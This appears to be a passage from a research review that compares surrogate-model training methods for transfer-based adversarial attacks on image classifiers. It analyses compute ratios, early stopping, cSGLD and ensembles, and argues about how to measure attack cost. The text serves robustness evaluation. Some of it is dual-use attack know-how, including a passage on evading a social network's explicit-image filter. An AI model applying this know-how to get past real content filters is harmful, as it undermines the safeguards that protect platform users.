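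There is good evidence that shorter training runs can produce better surrogates. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100, and used the weights from each epoch to attack ten targets. Transfer to every target peaked between epochs 51 and 55. On ImageNet, with cuts at epochs 30 and 60 of a 90-epoch run, transfer peaked shortly after one of the cuts for all targets except two vision transformers, where it levelled off.

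When the researchers cut the learning rate once, at epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125, transfer peaked just afterwards each time. A cut at epoch 25 gave a smaller peak, and a constant learning rate gave none. Stopping early helped just as much when the surrogate's training images contained mostly brittle features, which is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that it works because networks learn robust, more transferable features before brittle ones. *Going Further* instead links the peak to sharpness, which drops when the learning rate does and then slowly rises as training settles into narrow regions specific to that network.

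The table compares several ways to train a single ResNet-50 surrogate, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Compute is relative to full ordinary training, and success is averaged over ten targets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 compute | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet compute | ImageNet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 1 | 56.06% | 1 | 17.81% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 0.36 | 70.16% | 0.77 | 19.97% |
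| Sharpness-aware, efficient version | 1.22 | 77.49% | 1.23 | 34.92% |
| Sharpness-aware, best version | 2 | 85.72% | 2 | 53.14% |
| Slight adversarial training | 8 | 62.45% | 4 | 49.74% |

On CIFAR-10, stopping early saves almost two thirds of the compute and adds 14 points. On ImageNet the gain is only about two points, but for the compute ratio it only matters that the shorter run does no worse.

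How far the ratio could fall is a simple calculation. The ImageNet reference networks also cut their learning rate every 30 epochs. The early-stopped network used 0.77 of a 90-epoch run, or about 69 epochs. If 69-epoch networks worked as well in an ensemble as 130-epoch ones, the ratio for I-FGSM under L-infinity would become

$$2.51 \times \frac{69}{130} = 1.33$$

The advantage would disappear if an equally good reference network needed only $225 / 4.34 \approx 52$ epochs. On CIFAR-10 the break-even point is $300 / 3.76 \approx 80$ epochs. The reference networks there first cut their learning rate at epoch 75, so a peak within five epochs of the cut would fall at or just before the break-even point.

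These figures show how sensitive the ratio is, but they don't give a corrected value, because *Going Further* tested single surrogates, and early-stopped networks may complement one another less well than fully trained ones. The CIFAR-10 reference also used a different architecture and the Adam optimizer, so its peak may come at a different point in training. A fair comparison would also try to reduce cSGLD's training compute, since its ImageNet cycle length came from earlier work that wasn't about attacks, and shorter cycles might transfer just as well.

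A better control would be five independent networks, each trained for 45 epochs with a complete learning-rate schedule fitted to that length. Together they would take 225 epochs, the same as the cSGLD run. If they matched cSGLD, its compute saving would come mostly from shorter training rather than from restarting from earlier weights or adding noise.

Choosing when to stop also takes compute. The researchers picked the epoch by crafting 1,000 adversarial examples at every epoch and testing them on a separate set of validation targets. At 50 steps per example, this takes 7.5 million backward passes over 150 epochs, as many as the training itself. An attacker who stops a few epochs after a cut avoids most of this computation.

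The argument that an unlimited Deep Ensemble is the best surrogate applies only to networks trained exactly like the target, so early stopping doesn't contradict it. A network stopped early can still be the better choice for an attacker who has the compute for only a few networks. Finished networks are therefore a sensible unit for T-DEE, but multiplying T-DEE by the compute of a finished network can overstate the compute that ordinary training needs.

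Like Bayesian fine-tuning, sharpness-aware training also lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights, which doubles the compute. It gains about 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. Slight adversarial training, which uses very small perturbations, takes at least twice as much compute as sharpness-aware training and does worse on both datasets. *Going Further* doesn't test a pair of ordinary networks, which would match the doubled compute, so it can't show whether the pair or a single sharpness-aware network makes better use of that compute. But a high compute ratio against ordinary training clearly doesn't make a method the most efficient one available.

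### Other architectures and other targets

The headline ratios use one architecture per dataset, which for CIFAR-10 is PreResNet-110. Gubri and colleagues also attacked targets with four other architectures, using surrogates of the same architecture as the target. The table below shows the results of applying the T-DEE formula to those attacks. As in the held-out tests on CIFAR-10, the T-DEE equivalents are also compute ratios and are probably a little high.

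| Architecture | One network, L-infinity | Four networks, L-infinity | cSGLD, L-infinity | Equivalent, L-infinity | Equivalent, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 72.73% | 91.98% | 88.70% | 3.49 | above 4 |
| PreResNet-164 | 71.76% | 92.22% | 87.74% | 3.34 | above 4 |
| WideResNet | 60.84% | 83.24% | 68.43% | 2.02 | above 4 |
| VGG-16 | 38.35% | 70.89% | 42.91% | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| VGG-19 | 48.60% | 65.64% | 38.72% | below 1 | below 1 |

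Of the five architectures, the one used for the headline result is the most favourable to cSGLD under L-infinity. On VGG-19, cSGLD wastes compute, because one ordinary network beats it under both norms (46.76% against 39.76% under L2).

Training settings may matter more here than architecture. The ordinary surrogates use the same optimizer and learning rates as the targets, while cSGLD doesn't. The VGG targets classify only about 84% of unaltered images correctly, against 93% for the PreResNets, so the shared settings may suit VGG poorly and give its networks peculiarities that only the same settings reproduce. Retraining the VGG targets with better settings would test this. Without that test, the CIFAR-10 ratio supports conclusions only about PreResNets.

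The ranking of two surrogates can also reverse when the norm changes. In the earlier test with VGG-16 held out, four ordinary networks per architecture used four times the compute of cSGLD. They beat it under L-infinity, by 59.80% to 49.19%, but lost to it under L2, by 40.89% to 45.96%.

Vanished gradients probably explain the reversal. Changing the norm from L-infinity to L2 lowers cSGLD's success by 3 points and that of the ordinary networks by 19. Three of the four surrogate architectures are PreResNets or WideResNets, and single networks of those designs lose more than half their success under L2 against targets of the same design, while a single VGG-19 loses less than two points. A vanished gradient adds nothing to the average across architectures, so most of the averaged gradient may come from VGG-19. This is an inference, because Gubri and colleagues counted vanished gradients on this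 dataset only for PreResNet-110. Using the margin loss would also test it.

Targets vary at least as much as surrogates. When Wang and colleagues used four convolutional networks together as surrogates, the same attack succeeded on 93.8% of images against NRP and 20.6% against DiffPure, both defences that clean their inputs. The ranking of attacks also changes with the target. SVRE, which corrects the averaged gradient, beats plain averaging by about two points against the Swin transformer but loses to it by more than four against HGD, a defence that removes noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fair evaluation needs convolutional networks, transformers and defences among its targets.

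Transfer success also depends on how the target was trained. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that lowering the target's learning rate improved its robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. They derive an upper bound on transfer that depends on how similar the two models' gradients are and how smoothly each model's loss changes with the input. Low learning rates tend to produce less smooth models, which lowers the bound. A ratio measured on targets trained with one learning rate may therefore not hold for targets trained with another, even if the architecture and data are identical.

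Studies disagree about whether adversarially trained surrogates produce stronger or weaker transfer attacks than ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* reports that examples from adversarially trained surrogates consistently reduced accuracy more, while Fenaux and colleagues found them much weaker against undefended targets. The first result comes from one attack with a large budget of 16 and the second from nine attacks, so either difference could explain the conflict. Fenaux and colleagues' finding that a surrogate's robustness doesn't predict its transfer success is also uncertain. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but with only ten models a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

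Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were limited to image classifiers, to perturbations bounded by a norm, and to altered images fed directly to the target. The attacks could succeed considerably less often if the images had to be printed and photographed first.

### Whether compute is the right cost

Normalising by compute is meant to separate a method from the resources behind it. Without it, a team with more hardware can present a larger ensemble as a better idea. *Show Your Work* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about tuning language models. A team that tries more settings will usually find a better one, so the best result partly measures how many it tried. The paper proposes plotting the expected score of the best of $n$ trained models against $n$, and the model with the highest expected score can change as $n$ increases. Dodge and colleagues used this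 method to estimate the budgets behind published results. In one case the baselines had received too little tuning, and in another the researchers had used about 18 GPU-days without reporting it.

Normalised figures need careful statistics, however. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimator of expected best performance is biased and tends to err downwards. For example, if two runs score 70 and 80, drawing two scores with replacement gives 70 both times in a quarter of cases. The estimated best of two is therefore 77.5, although the better run scored 80. Tang and colleagues derive an unbiased alternative, which anyone who estimates the best of several surrogates by resampling a small pool should use.

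The first objection to a compute ratio is that compute is only one of several measures of efficiency. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) shows that parameters, flops and speed can rank the same models in opposite orders, so researchers can misrepresent efficiency, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the measure that favours their model. A summary on the research news site *Synced* (He, 2021) describes two vision transformers, one with 48 layers and one with fewer but wider layers. The deeper model looks more efficient by flops or parameters, but the wider one isn't necessarily slower, because more of its operations can run at the same time.

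The ImageNet surrogates show the same kind of reversal. Here are cSGLD and five independent ResNet-50 networks, whose success rates under I-FGSM and L-infinity are about two points apart:

| Cost | cSGLD | Five networks | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, in epochs | 225 | 650 | cSGLD |
| Waiting time with five machines, in epochs | 225 | 130 | Five networks |
| Sets of weights to store | 15 | 5 | Five networks |
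| Backward passes per image | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Further training if the five are online | 225 | 0 | Five networks |

All of these rows are correct. An attacker short of hardware cares about the first, and one short of time cares about the second. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) calls training time the direct measure of efficiency and notes that it is proportional to the cost of renting hardware. Epochs or flops are still better for comparing results from different laboratories, as long as nobody presents them as a measure of all the resources an attack requires.

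Attacks that query the target have a similar problem, because counting only some of the queries can understate the resources an attack needs. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) consider someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's filter. Earlier "stealthy" attacks limited the number of queries that the filter flags, because about ten flagged posts lead to a suspended account. A hundred flagged queries would get about ten accounts suspended. But those attacks also made around a million unflagged queries. At 2,400 posts a day per account, they would require some 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one at each daily limit.

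The second objection, in the last row of the table, is that published weights are free. Given the distinction between full and added compute, this counts against the ratio as an estimate of an attacker's effort, but much less as a comparison of training methods.

Security evaluators have a third reason to be wary of compute-normalised results, because they need the strongest attack, however inefficient, to learn how badly a determined attacker could damage the target. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) advises attackers to use as many surrogates of each kind as the budget allows. It also advises mixing ordinary and adversarially trained networks before mixing architectures, because dropping one kind of training hurts transfer more than dropping one family of designs. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 target still classifies 9.2% of the images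 correctly when the surrogate is cSGLD, but only 1.7% when the surrogates are fifteen independent networks. An evaluator who picked cSGLD for its good compute ratio would therefore make the target look five times as robust as it does against the stronger attack.

Compute still matters to the evaluator, whose budget is limited. But the useful figure is the highest success rate that any known method reaches within that budget, and the most efficient method at one budget may not achieve the highest rate at another.

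A single compute ratio describes one point on a curve, so it can't show how the advantage changes with the training budget. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, cSGLD reached a success rate of 87.20% after two cycles, or 100 epochs. That matches 2.5 to 2.7 ordinary networks, depending on the interpolation, which gives a compute ratio of roughly 8. By 300 epochs, where gains became noisy, the ratio is 3.76. If success then stayed about the same up to 900 epochs, the ratio would fall to about 1.25, and a Deep Ensemble would overtake cSGLD at roughly 1,130 epochs. These ratios are approximate because the early and late figures come from separate experiments, but the decline is much too large for that to explain it. The published ratio of 3.76 would therefore be misleading for training budgets of both 100 and 1,500 epochs, which call for different methods.
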